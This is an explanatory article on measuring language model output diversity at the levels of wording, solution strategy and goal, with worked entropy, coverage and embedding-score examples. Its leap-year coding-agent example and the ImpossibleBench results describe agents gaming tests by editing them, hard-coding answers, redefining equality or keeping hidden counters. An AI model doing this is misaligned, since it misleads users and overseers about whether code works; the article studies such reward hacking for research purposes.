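# Measuring language model diversity at the levels of wording, solution strategy and goal

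## Three ways in which a model's outputs can differ

Given a prompt, a large language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the step until the output is complete. Two runs on the same prompt will usually draw different tokens at some point, after which the outputs can diverge. Output diversity is the extent of this divergence. Researchers care about it partly because a user who asks for ten story ideas wants ten different ones, and partly because ten attempts at a hard problem help little if they all fail in the same way.

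Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, describes a model as a tree of texts in which each branch is a possible next token and the model spreads its probability over all the complete paths. One output is only one path, so it shows almost nothing about how the probability is spread. Diversity is therefore a property of a sample set, meaning several outputs drawn from one model on one prompt. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, instead measured diversity across one output for each of many prompts. This suits their interest in general vocabulary and grammar, but such a collection can also look varied simply because the prompts were. Diversity also depends on the sampling temperature. Raising it above 1 flattens the probabilities, so that unlikely tokens turn up more often, as *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) explains.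 Diversity figures taken at different temperatures are therefore not comparable.

### Training and the standard measurements

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of a model's training, adjusts the model to give high probability to each token of existing text (maximising likelihood). If half the worked solutions in that text factorise a quadratic and half complete the square, a model that predicts well has to give both methods substantial probability.

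In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a later stage of training, the model writes several outputs for each problem. An automatic checker marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of those that passed. The checker might compare mathematical answers or, as *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) notes, run a suite of tests on code. Every output that passes earns the same reward whatever its method or style, so the reward does nothing to preserve a second correct method.

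People who run such training usually watch token entropy, the model's average uncertainty about the next token. At each step the uncertainty is −Σ p ln p, summed over the possible tokens, where p is the probability of each. It is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps, and attributes the fall to a feedback loop. Reinforcement concentrates probability on whatever has already succeeded, so the model has fewer alternatives to try, and this concentrates probability further. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, caution that average token entropy differs from the entropy of complete outputs. It combines right answers with wrong ones, and reasoning with formatting.

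Other measurements start from the finished texts. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, made so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Guo and colleagues score the variety of meaning in a collection as the average distance between the embeddings of every pair of sentences. But embeddings can also reflect style, as Nguyen and Ploeger (2025) point out in *We Need to Measure Data Diversity in NLP*.

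Then there is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k outputs is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to the paper that introduced Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. To estimate it, one draws n independent outputs, counts the c correct ones, and works out how often a random choice of k from the n would miss all of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. With ten outputs, three of them correct, and k = 2, pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. *LUMOS* (2026) observes that the formula does not account for diversity among the correct solutions. Pass@2 would be the same whether the three correct outputs were copies of one solution or three unrelated solutions.

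### One failing test, several fixes

Suppose a program has a function that decides whether a year is a leap year by checking only whether it is divisible by four. The function is wrong about 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. A unit test, a small piece of code that runs the function and compares the result with an expected value, fails because of this mistake. A user tells a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to fix the failing test.

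That instruction leaves room for two goals. The agent may be after working code, with the passing test as evidence that the code works, or it may be after a passing test and nothing more. There are also several methods available:

| What the agent submits | Passes the test for 1900 | Correct for 2000 and 2100 | Goal it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the function by adding the century rule | Yes | Yes | Either |
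| Rewrites the module around a standard calendar library | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Edits the test so that it expects the wrong answer | Yes | No, wrong for 2100 | Usually a passing test |
| Hard-codes the answer "no" for the year 1900 | Yes | No, wrong for 2100 | A passing test |

The last two rows describe reported behaviour. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) starts from a developer's complaint that an assistant had deleted the test file instead of fixing the bug. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists tampering with the tests and fitting code to the visible tests as separate ways coding agents game their checks.

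Wording-level diversity is variation in words, notation, layout or order of presentation that leaves the method unchanged. For example, the agent adds the century rule as a single compact line in one run, and as three nested conditions with a paragraph of explanation above them in another. In both runs the agent is trying to write working code and uses the same method.

Strategy-level diversity is variation in the method used to reach an outcome. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, call it approach-level diversity and give criteria for it in mathematics. For example, two runs differ only at this level if both aim at working code and share the same terse style, but one repairs the condition and the other uses the calendar library instead. Their texts also differ, because a new method needs new code, but everything that could vary without a change of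 method stays the same.

Goal-level diversity is variation in which outcome the agent pursues, as distinct from which outcome it reaches. Two runs can submit identical patches and still differ in goal. For example, one run adds the century rule because the function was wrong. The other adds it because that was the quickest way to get the test to pass, and would have edited the test if that had been quicker. The runs differ in what they would have done under other conditions, which can't be determined from the patch alone.

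An edited test is stronger evidence about the goal, but it isn't proof, because an agent that believes the test is wrong may edit it while still aiming for working code. Failure on further tests isn't proof either. An agent that sincerely tries to repair the function might remember that century years are not usually leap years but forget that 2000 was one. Its code then passes the visible test and fails a hidden one, just as the hard-coded version does. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how models learn to game such checks, therefore does not treat passing the visible test and failing a hidden one as evidence of gaming by itself.

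Researchers can distinguish the two goals by changing the situation so that they call for different behaviour. Zhong and colleagues altered tests until they contradicted the written specification, and told the agents to put the specification first, so an agent could pass only by violating it. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks built from real bugs in open-source software, with one expected value altered, and 2.9% of the time on short programming puzzles altered in the same way. In a version of the puzzles with directly contradictory tests, stricter instructions reduced its pass rate from 92% to 1%. Such an experiment identifies the goal a model pursues in a particular setting under particular instructions, and a large change in either can change the result.

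In the same study, some models used more strategies than others to reach the same goal. On the contradictory version of the real-bug tasks, the models violated the specification at broadly similar rates, so counting how often they cheated would not reveal this difference. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats. GPT-5 and o3 spread theirs over four methods, each with a share above 14%: editing tests, special-casing them, redefining what "equal" means, and keeping a hidden count so that the same call returned different results. These shares are approximate because another language model classified the cheats.

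### What a fall in diversity can mean

Suppose a diversity score is lower for a hundred runs of the leap-year agent after RLVR than for a hundred runs before it. The agent may still repair and rewrite in the same proportions as before but now write in a uniform style, which code reviewers will welcome. Or it may have stopped rewriting and now patch the function in place on every run, which works for the leap-year bug but will be a serious handicap if the next bug comes from the design of the module. The score could also have fallen because the runs no longer divide between the two goals. In that case, which goal survived matters more than how far the score fell. Training has succeeded if the agent now always aims for working code, but if it aims only to pass the test, training has produced an agent that reliably cheats.

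Yu and colleagues argue that token entropy may drop during mathematical training because the model makes fewer errors, expresses the same solutions in a more standard way, or loses correct strategies. They compared six RLVR methods at two model sizes, and the trained models ranked differently by entropy than by accuracy.

Loss of variety measurably harms performance in some cases. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) examines models that, after training, do better when given one attempt but worse when given many. If the original model solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 256 attempts have about a 92% chance of including a correct one. RLVR, however, typically uses a small group of outputs at a time, and a group of eight contains no correct output about 92% of the time. Meanwhile, training on other problems can shift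 the model's probabilities, and the rare solution may disappear before training has reinforced it. This explanation doesn't distinguish between correct outputs that use different methods. Lee and colleagues compared the methods and found fewer distinct strategies among correct solutions after RLVR, even with training methods meant to preserve diversity.

Which losses matter also depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) sorts prompts into eight categories, each with its own definition of a meaningful difference. For "How many divisors does 196 have?", the method may vary but the answer should not. For "Name one Spanish-speaking country", a meaningful difference is a different country, and for a riddle, it is a difference in the creative elements. A single score applied to all the categories will reward unwanted variation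 in some of them.

### Whether a score measures what it is said to measure

A diversity score is valid if it responds to what it is said to measure and not to something else. The idea comes from the social sciences, where much of what researchers study cannot be observed directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which has to be inferred from indicators such as income and education, and they insist that validity is always a matter of degree. Strategy-level diversity is similar because one has to infer a model's methods, whereas one can count its words. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models and found that 53.4% offered any evidence of validity. Nguyen and Ploeger say that diversity measures in particular are rarely evaluated.

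One test of a measure is whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, which is called convergent validity. Jain and colleagues had people mark pairs of responses as meaningfully different or not, and asked language models to make the same decision. The LLM judges that used the eight-way scheme correlated with the majority label at 0.90 or higher, above scores based on shared words or embeddings. The study left out mathematics problems because the annotators lacked the training to judge them, so it provides no evidence that the judges work on those problems. Jacobs and Wallach also warn that agreement is weak evidence when the second measure is itself untested. Two scores that both respond to wording will agree closely, but may both be wrong about strategy.

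A valid score should also have discriminant validity, meaning that it doesn't change when only irrelevant things change. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a depression questionnaire, which should not measure anxiety. Similarly, renaming the variables in the repaired leap-year function should not change a score for strategy. Lee and colleagues ran a comparable test on mathematical solutions. On both word-based and embedding-based distances, light rewording moved solutions with the same approach further apart than solutions with different approaches. This makes those distances poor measures of strategy, but it isn't a flaw in a measure of wording, which should change when the wording does. Whether a score is valid therefore depends on the level it is meant to measure.

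The remaining test is whether a score predicts something useful that was not used to compute it. If strategy-level diversity matters, sample sets with more strategies should gain more from repeated attempts, and Lee and colleagues found that they do. However, *Position* (2024), a critique of researchers' diversity claims about datasets, warns that better performance may come from shortcuts rather than diversity. For example, a score that rose with the number of correct outputs would predict pass@k well even if it ignored strategy. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by comparing sets of equal size, sampled so that the expected quality of a single solution did not depend on how many strategies the set covered.

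## Dividing a model's entropy among the levels, and estimating each part

A sample set can vary in goal, strategy and wording at once, and a single diversity figure doesn't show how much of the variation belongs to each. In theory, entropy can be divided exactly among the three levels. The entropy formula for single tokens also works for whole outputs if the sum covers every output the model might write. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits, and a choice between two equally likely options has one bit of entropy. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one bit equals about 0.69 nats.

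### The chain rule

Call the complete output Y, its strategy S and its goal G. Assume for the moment that the text of an output settles both labels, so that anyone who reads it knows its strategy and its goal. The probability of one particular output y is then a product, in which the bar means "given":

p(y) = p(g) × p(s | g) × p(y | s, g)

Suppose the leap-year agent aims for working code in half of its runs, uses the calendar library in half of those, and then writes each of four versions of the code equally often. Any one of these versions has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/16. Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum, and averaging over all the outputs gives the chain rule:

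H(Y) = H(G) + H(S | G) + H(Y | S, G)

H(G) is the uncertainty about the goal, H(S | G) is the uncertainty about the strategy once the goal is known, and H(Y | S, G) is the uncertainty about the exact text once both are known. The last two are conditional entropies. *Meaning to Form* (2019), a study of how far the forms of words reflect their meanings, describes conditional entropy as the average number of additional bits needed to represent one thing when another is already known. The three terms add up to the total entropy under Shannon's standard definition, but not under every definition of entropy. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) defines an entropy of meanings for which the equality weakens to an inequality.

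Now imagine three agents, each of which chooses with equal probability among all its possible outputs:

| Agent | Goals | Strategies per goal | Wordings per strategy | Goal bits | Strategy bits | Wording bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

If training turned A into B, the total would stay at four bits, but all variety in goals and strategies would disappear. If training turned A into C, the total would halve, but only some variety in wording would be lost. A change from B to C would also halve the total, even though the agent had gained a second goal and a second strategy for each goal. The total alone therefore doesn't show which level narrowed, or whether one of them widened.

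Total entropy can change even when the mix of correct solutions does not. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised form of RLVR that multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor and reduces the total probability of the incorrect ones to compensate. Its example has one correct output and one incorrect output. An update that raises the probability of the correct output from 10% to 50% increases the entropy from 0.325 to 0.693 nats. Starting at 50%, the same update raises that probability to 90%, and the entropy falls to 0.325 nats. With many correct outputs, total entropy could also rise or fall, but the proportions among them would not change.

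The division also depends on the order of the terms. Suppose that half of the runs aim for working code and always repair the function, while the other half aim for a passing test and always hard-code the answer. The two strategies are equally common, so the entropy over strategies is one bit. With goal before strategy, the chain rule assigns that bit to the goal, and H(S | G) is zero because runs with the same goal always use the same strategy. If strategy came first, the bit would be assigned to strategy instead. A count of strategies made without goal labels can therefore include goal-level variation, and a drop in that count may only mean that the agent has stopped hard-coding answers.

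*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a theoretical paper on how RLVR makes strategies disappear, uses a similar division. It adds up the probabilities of all outputs that share a strategy, then derives separate equations for how outputs compete within a strategy and how strategies compete with each other. The derivation assumes that these two processes run at different speeds, which lets it treat several quantities as constant while probability shifts between strategies. If the speeds also differ in practice, a fall in total entropy throughout training may reflect losses at different levels at different times.

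### Labels that the text does not settle

Two runs can submit the same patch with different goals, so the assumption that the text settles both labels is often false. The correction comes from working out the joint entropy of text and labels in two ways. Taking the labels first gives H(G) + H(S | G) + H(Y | S, G), as before. Taking the text first gives H(Y) + H(G, S | Y), where H(G, S | Y) is the uncertainty about the labels for someone who has read the text. These are the same quantity, so:

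H(Y) = H(G) + H(S | G) + H(Y | S, G) − H(G, S | Y)

For example, suppose the goal is working code in half of the runs and a passing test in the other half. Runs with the first goal always repair the function, while runs with the second repair it half of the time and hard-code the answer otherwise. Each strategy always produces the same wording. H(G) is then 1 bit, H(S | G) is 0.5 bits because only half of the runs have any choice of strategy, and the wording term is zero, for a total of 1.5 bits. But the entropy of the texts is only 0.81 bits, because there are just two of them, the repair in three quarters of the runs and the hard-coded answer in one quarter. The difference of 0.69 bits is the average uncertainty about the goal that remains after reading a patch. A hard-coded answer shows that the goal was a passing test, but after a repair the odds are only two to one that it was working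 code.

A reader of these patches can therefore recover only 0.31 bits of the one bit of goal-level variation. If the runs that aim for a passing test always repaired the function too, the reader could recover none of it, and the outputs would look the same as those of an agent with a single goal. More samples from the same prompt wouldn't help, because each new patch would be as ambiguous as the last. The correction is usually much smaller for strategies, since a written-out solution normally shows its method. Goals are harder to identify because behaviour on one task rarely shows which goal the model has, which is why Zhong and colleagues had to alter the tests.

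The correction is also needed when the labeller is inconsistent. If a judge chose between two strategies by tossing a coin, its labels for many identical texts would have about one bit of strategy entropy. All of it would come from the judge, and subtracting H(G, S | Y) would remove it.

Even a consistent labeller has to decide how finely to divide the outputs. Suppose the labeller decides that, of agent A's four wordings of each solution, the two with nested conditions follow a different strategy from the two with a single compact expression. One bit then moves from wording to strategy, so the division changes from 1 + 1 + 2 bits to 1 + 2 + 1, but the agent's total entropy stays the same.

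Real labellers differ in this way. Lee and colleagues had two language models sort correct solutions by strategy, all from the same model before any RLVR. One judge found an average of 2.30 strategies in each set of 16 solutions, and the other found 2.03. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, had GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 group the same summaries of solutions. The two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.72, where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Comparisons of models before and after training should therefore use the same labeller and instructions throughout.

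### Token entropy and answer entropy

The chain rule also applies token by token. The entropy of a complete output is the expected sum of the token entropies at each step, so average token entropy is roughly the total entropy divided by the output length. This average is convenient because it can be computed directly from the model's probabilities, without labels.

Wu and colleagues examined how closely token entropy follows the variety of final answers. They gave five sets of mathematics problems to five models trained with RLVR and to the four models from which that training had started. The models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and each answered every question 32 times at a temperature of 0.6. Wu and colleagues averaged token entropy over each response, then over the responses. For answer entropy, they applied the entropy formula to the frequencies of the final answers, including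 wrong ones, and counted unfinished responses together as one more answer. The table gives averages over the five problem sets, before and after RLVR.

| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 10,422 → 6,479 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% → 75.2% | 0.37 → 0.23 | 0.75 → 0.50 | 7,745 → 6,995 |
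| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% → 74.7% | 0.37 → 0.16 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 7,745 → 10,096 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% → 79.6% | 0.33 → 0.14 | 0.54 → 0.38 | 6,755 → 8,697 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 1,426 → 4,989 |

Answer entropy fell for every model on every problem set. Token entropy fell for three models but rose for ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B, which became less certain of the next token and more consistent in their answers. The two 7B models, which started from the same original model, also break the expected pattern. On all five problem sets, Skywork-OR1-7B has lower token entropy than AceReason-7B but higher answer entropy.

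Response length may explain part of this. Multiplying ProRL-1.5B's average token entropy by its average response length gives roughly 4,600 nats per response before training and 3,400 after. The entropy of its complete outputs therefore probably fell even though its token entropy rose. The same calculation for DAPO-32B gives a more than fivefold increase, although its answers became far more concentrated. These products are approximate because token entropy may vary with response length and the sampling settings exclude some unlikely tokens.

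Still, four equally common strategies have an entropy of only 1.39 nats. If a model's total is several thousand nats, it could lose three of those strategies and the loss would lower the total by less than a tenth of a percent. Almost all the entropy of a long response lies in how the model writes it, including the detours and false starts that a strategy label ignores.

A final answer is the outcome of a run, whatever the model was aiming for, so answer entropy doesn't measure goal-level diversity. If 32 attempts at a competition problem end in nine different numbers, many of them probably went wrong. In Wu and colleagues' data, accuracy rose wherever answer entropy fell, as one would expect if errors disappeared and the answers gathered on the correct one. Runs with different goals can also reach the same answer, for instance when the model derives it in one run and guesses what the checker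 will accept in another. Answer entropy doesn't measure strategy diversity either, because 32 correct answers have an answer entropy of zero whether the model used one method or ten.

More varied answers can be an advantage on hard problems. Yeo and colleagues examined problems that the original model solved in at most a quarter of its attempts. After training with their method, two responses to the same problem shared a final answer 10.1% of the time, compared with 16.6% after training with GRPO, a standard RLVR algorithm. They count the lower rate in their method's favour because a model that repeats one wrong answer wastes its attempts.

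In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained one 7B model with GRPO under many settings and found a strong positive correlation between its token entropy and the diversity of its responses during training. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, compared finished models that differed in training recipe and starting point. Token entropy may therefore track changes in diversity fairly well within one training run but be a poor measure for comparing different models. Its relationship to accuracy was inconsistent even in Jin and colleagues' runs, where its rank correlation with average accuracy ranged from 0.63 on an instruction-following test to −0.89 on a coding test.

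A resampling experiment by Yeo and colleagues shows more directly what token entropy measures. They cut responses off just before a stretch of 32 tokens and had the model continue each one 64 times. For correct responses from Qwen3-4B-Base, two continuations shared their first 29.1 tokens on average where the original stretch had low entropy, but only their first 4.1 where it had high entropy. High token entropy therefore marks places where texts diverge, but the divergence may be a new method or just another way to begin the sentence. In the same study, the training method that covered the most strategies ended training with lower token entropy than two of the other methods, although the researchers measured entropy on a related model, not the one whose strategies they counted.

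### Estimating entropy from a small sample

Nobody can list every output a model might write, so researchers label a sample and put the observed frequencies into the entropy formula. The result is too low on average. For example, if a model uses two strategies equally often, its strategy entropy is 1 bit. In a sample of two solutions, the formula gives 1 bit if the strategies differ, which happens half the time, and 0 otherwise, so the average estimate is 0.5 bits. Larger samples reduce the error, but the estimate still omits any strategy that doesn't appear in the sample.

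*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this error for the variety of meanings in models' answers to factual questions, using five models and four sets of questions. The true entropy is unknown, so the reference was an estimate from 100 responses that also used the model's probabilities. With ten responses, a common number in such work, the simple estimate was below the reference on average. According to *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026), this happens when there are so many rare kinds that most of them go unseen.

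Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch, and their corrections also work for strategies. Suppose 32 correct solutions to one problem use four strategies, with counts of 28, 2, 1 and 1. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next solution will use an unseen strategy by dividing the number of strategies seen exactly once by the sample size. Here that is 2/32, or about 6%. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks the observed frequencies by this 6%, then gives extra weight to rare strategies to compensate for those the sample probably missed. For these counts, it raises the estimated entropy from 0.51 to 0.69 nats.

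McCabe and colleagues devised a variant that also uses how far the responses imply one another. It had a smaller mean squared error than the simple estimate for every combination of model and question set. On biomedical questions, where the simple estimate did worst overall, the error fell from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83. McCabe and colleagues also warn that the estimate may be too high rather than too low if a labeller mistakes small changes of wording for new meanings, because the sample will then appear to contain kinds that don't exist. A strategy judge that divides solutions too finely would cause the same error.

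These results are easier to read as effective numbers, which are the exponentials of the entropies. *Grammar Specialization through Entropy Thresholds* shows that N equally likely states have an entropy of ln N, so their effective number is N. Four equally common strategies, for example, have an effective number of 4. Counts of 28, 2, 1 and 1 have an effective number of only 1.66, or 2.00 after the Chao–Shen correction, because one strategy is far more common than the others. The sums in the chain rule become products, so agent A's outputs have an effective number of 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. The effective number of ProRL-1.5B's answers to a typical question fell from about 3.7 to about 1.9.

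The bias is a particular problem for comparisons before and after training, because researchers often look for strategies only among correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 32 attempts before training and in 30 afterwards. The estimate for the original model comes from a sample one fifth the size, so it will usually be further below the true value. A real loss of strategies could then look smaller than it was, or even like a gain. Comparing equal numbers of correct solutions avoids this.

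A model may also still use a strategy that is missing from a sample of its solutions. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, calculate that if a model fails a question in all 256 attempts, its chance of success could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. For n failed attempts, this upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so a strategy that doesn't appear in 32 correct solutions could still account for almost 9% of the correct solutions the model would write.

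### Strategy coverage

Strategy coverage, or cov@N, is the expected number of distinct strategies in N correct samples. To estimate it, researchers collect a larger set of n correct samples and work out the average number of strategies over all the subsets of k that they could pick from it. If n_s of the n samples use strategy s, a random subset of k misses that strategy with probability C(n − n_s, k) / C(n, k), just as in the formula for pass@k. Subtracting this from 1 gives the probability that the strategy appears, and adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of strategies:

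cov@k = Σ over s of [1 − C(n − n_s, k) / C(n, k)]

When k is 8 and the 32 solutions have counts of 28, 2, 1 and 1, any eight solutions must include the dominant strategy, because only four solutions use another one. The dominant strategy therefore contributes 1. The strategy with two solutions contributes 1 − (24 × 23)/(32 × 31), or 0.44, and each strategy with a single solution contributes 8/32, or 0.25. The total is about 1.94, although the sample contains four strategies.

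Coverage depends on how evenly the model uses its strategies, and on k:

| Counts of the four strategies | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28, 2, 1, 1 | 1 | 1.94 | 2.76 | 4 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 1 | 3.72 | 4.00 | 4 |

Coverage does not distinguish the two sets at k = 1 or k = 32, but at k = 8 one set has almost twice the coverage of the other. At k = 2, coverage equals two minus the proportion of matching pairs, the figure Yeo and colleagues reported for final answers.

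Unlike the simple entropy estimate, this estimate has no downward bias. Any eight of 32 independent samples are also eight independent samples, so the average over all such subsets has the correct expected value. But coverage only describes what to expect from k samples and doesn't estimate how many strategies are too rare to have appeared.

Papers also differ over which samples to include. Lee and colleagues draw only from correct solutions, so accuracy doesn't affect the expected count. Because this requires many correct solutions, they kept only problems for which every version of their 3B model had produced at least 16. This makes the comparison fairer, but it leaves out the hardest problems, where a lost strategy may have been the only one that worked.

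Yeo and colleagues instead draw k samples from all the attempts, right or wrong, and count the strategies among the correct ones. *EliteReplay* (2026) does the same under the name U@k, and notes that it equals pass@k if all the correct samples share one strategy. This version combines accuracy with diversity. Suppose 32 attempts include two correct solutions by each of two strategies, which gives a coverage of 0.89 at k = 8. If all 32 attempts succeed after training, with 16 solutions by each strategy, coverage rises to 2.00. This helps a user with eight attempts, but the model still uses the same two strategies in the same proportions.

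Yeo and colleagues then divide by the number of successful strategies that all the methods they compare found between them, so adding another method can lower the others' scores. With any of these versions, a model that replaced both of its strategies with two new ones could have the same coverage as before. *EliteReplay* therefore separately measures how well training retains the original model's strategies, using questions on which that model had found at least two.

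## Scores computed from words and from embeddings

Strategy entropy and strategy coverage require a person or a model to read and label every solution first. Surface scores need no labels, because a program computes them from the words of the outputs or from their embeddings, without judging method or goal.

Suppose the leap-year agent summarises its fix in one line at the end of each run. Three such summaries are short enough to score by hand:

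1. add the century rule
2. add the missing century rule
3. use the calendar library

The first two describe one strategy in slightly different words, and the third describes another strategy.

### Scores that count words

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. Distinct-n is the share of n-grams in a sample set that are different from one another:

distinct-n = number of different n-grams / total number of n-grams

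The three summaries contain 13 words, of which 8 are distinct, so distinct-1 is 8/13, or 0.62. They contain 10 two-word sequences, of which 8 are distinct, so distinct-2 is 0.80. Guo and colleagues call this ratio Unique-n and average it over n = 1, 2 and 3. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2025) adds the ratios for n = 1 to 4, so its version has a maximum of 4 instead of 1.

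Distinct-n pools all the outputs, which means that it can't separate repetition within one output from repetition between outputs. An n-gram distance compares two outputs at a time. One common version is:

distance = 1 − (number of n-grams in both outputs) / (number of n-grams in either output)

Summaries 1 and 2 contain five distinct two-word sequences in total and share two of them, so their distance is 0.6. Summary 3 shares none with the others, so its distance from each is 1. The average distance over the three pairs is 0.87.

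Self-BLEU adapts BLEU, a score for machine translation that measures how much of a translation also occurs in reference translations written by people. In the usual version of Self-BLEU, each output in turn takes the place of the translation and all the others serve as references:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Here p_n is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference, and b, which equals 1 in this example, is a penalty for outputs shorter than the references. N is normally 4, but this example uses 2 because the summaries are so short. All four words of summary 1 occur in the other summaries, as do two of its three two-word sequences, so its score is √(1 × 2/3), or 0.82. Summary 2 scores √(4/5 × 2/4), or 0.63. Summary 3 scores 0 because none of its two-word sequences occurs elsewhere. The average, 0.48, is the Self-BLEU of the set. Because a higher value means more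 repetition, many papers report 1 − Self-BLEU instead.

The compression ratio uses an ordinary file compressor such as gzip, which shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with brief references to an earlier occurrence:

compression ratio = size of the joined outputs / size after compression

If 32 solutions total 64,000 bytes and gzip reduces them to 16,000, the compression ratio is 4. Higher ratios mean more repetition, but a ratio well above 1 is normal. Shaib and colleagues found a ratio of 2.28 for journalists' summaries of 500 different news articles. They also computed a variant in which every word is first replaced with its part of speech. Summaries 1 and 3 of the leap-year fix then become identical (verb, article, noun, noun), so this variant responds to repeated sentence patterns.

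None of these scores depends on meaning. Suppose summary 3 had been "insert the hundred-year check", which describes the same strategy as the other two. Like the original, it has four words and shares only "the" with the other summaries. Distinct-1, distinct-2, the n-gram distance and Self-BLEU would all stay the same, although the set would contain one strategy instead of two.

### Distances between embeddings

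Embeddings are meant to solve this problem. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise cosine distance of n outputs is:

D = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs

If summaries 1 and 2 had a similarity of 0.95, and summary 3 had a similarity of 0.80 to each, the distances would be 0.05, 0.20 and 0.20, so D would be 0.15. Cosine similarity can be as low as −1, so the distance can in principle reach 2. Guo and colleagues therefore halve the distance, and would report 0.075 for the same set.

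An average distance doesn't show how the outputs are arranged. Four outputs might form two pairs of identical outputs, with zero similarity between the pairs. Two of the six distances are then 0 and four are 1, so D is 0.67. D is also 0.67 for four outputs that all differ from each other, if every pair has a similarity of one third.

The Vendi score distinguishes these two sets. To compute it, one fills an n × n table K with the similarity of every output to every other, including 1 for each output's similarity to itself, and divides the table by n. The eigenvalues of K/n, written λ₁ to λ_n, are numbers that describe how much of the set lies along each of n independent directions. They add up to 1, so the entropy formula works on them as it does on probabilities, and the Vendi score is the corresponding effective number:

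Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Identical outputs all lie along one direction, which gives a single eigenvalue of 1 and a score of 1. If n outputs have no similarity at all, there are n eigenvalues of 1/n and the score is n. For the two identical pairs, K/n is:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
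| Output 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Its eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 0. The entropy is ln 2, so the score is 2, which matches the number of kinds of output in the set. For the four outputs with a similarity of one third, the eigenvalues are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the score is 3.46.

Outputs that answer the same prompt are unlikely to have zero similarity, because they share a subject, a vocabulary and often the same names and numbers. Suppose four outputs use four different strategies, but every pair has a similarity of 0.9. When all pairs have the same similarity s, one eigenvalue is (1 + (n − 1)s)/n and the rest are (1 − s)/n. Here that gives 0.925 once and 0.025 three times. The entropy is 0.072 + 3 × 0.092, or 0.35, so the Vendi score is about 1.42, whereas a count of strategies would give 4. Two strategies used twice each, with identical texts within a strategy and a similarity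 of 0.9 between strategies, would score 1.22 instead of 2.

Real similarities can be this high. *Know Thy Reasoner* (Choraria, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) measured up to 32 responses per question from eight models on hard mathematics problems. Responses from the instruction-tuned Nemotron-3 30B had a mean pairwise similarity of 0.89. A set of 32 responses with that average can have a Vendi score of at most about 2.0, even if each response uses a different method. The Vendi score is mathematically an effective number of outputs, but it can't be read as an effective number of strategies.

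### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy replaces degrees of similarity with groups. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A language model checks whether two outputs entail each other, and outputs that do so in both directions go into the same group. The score is then the entropy over groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) ln p(group)

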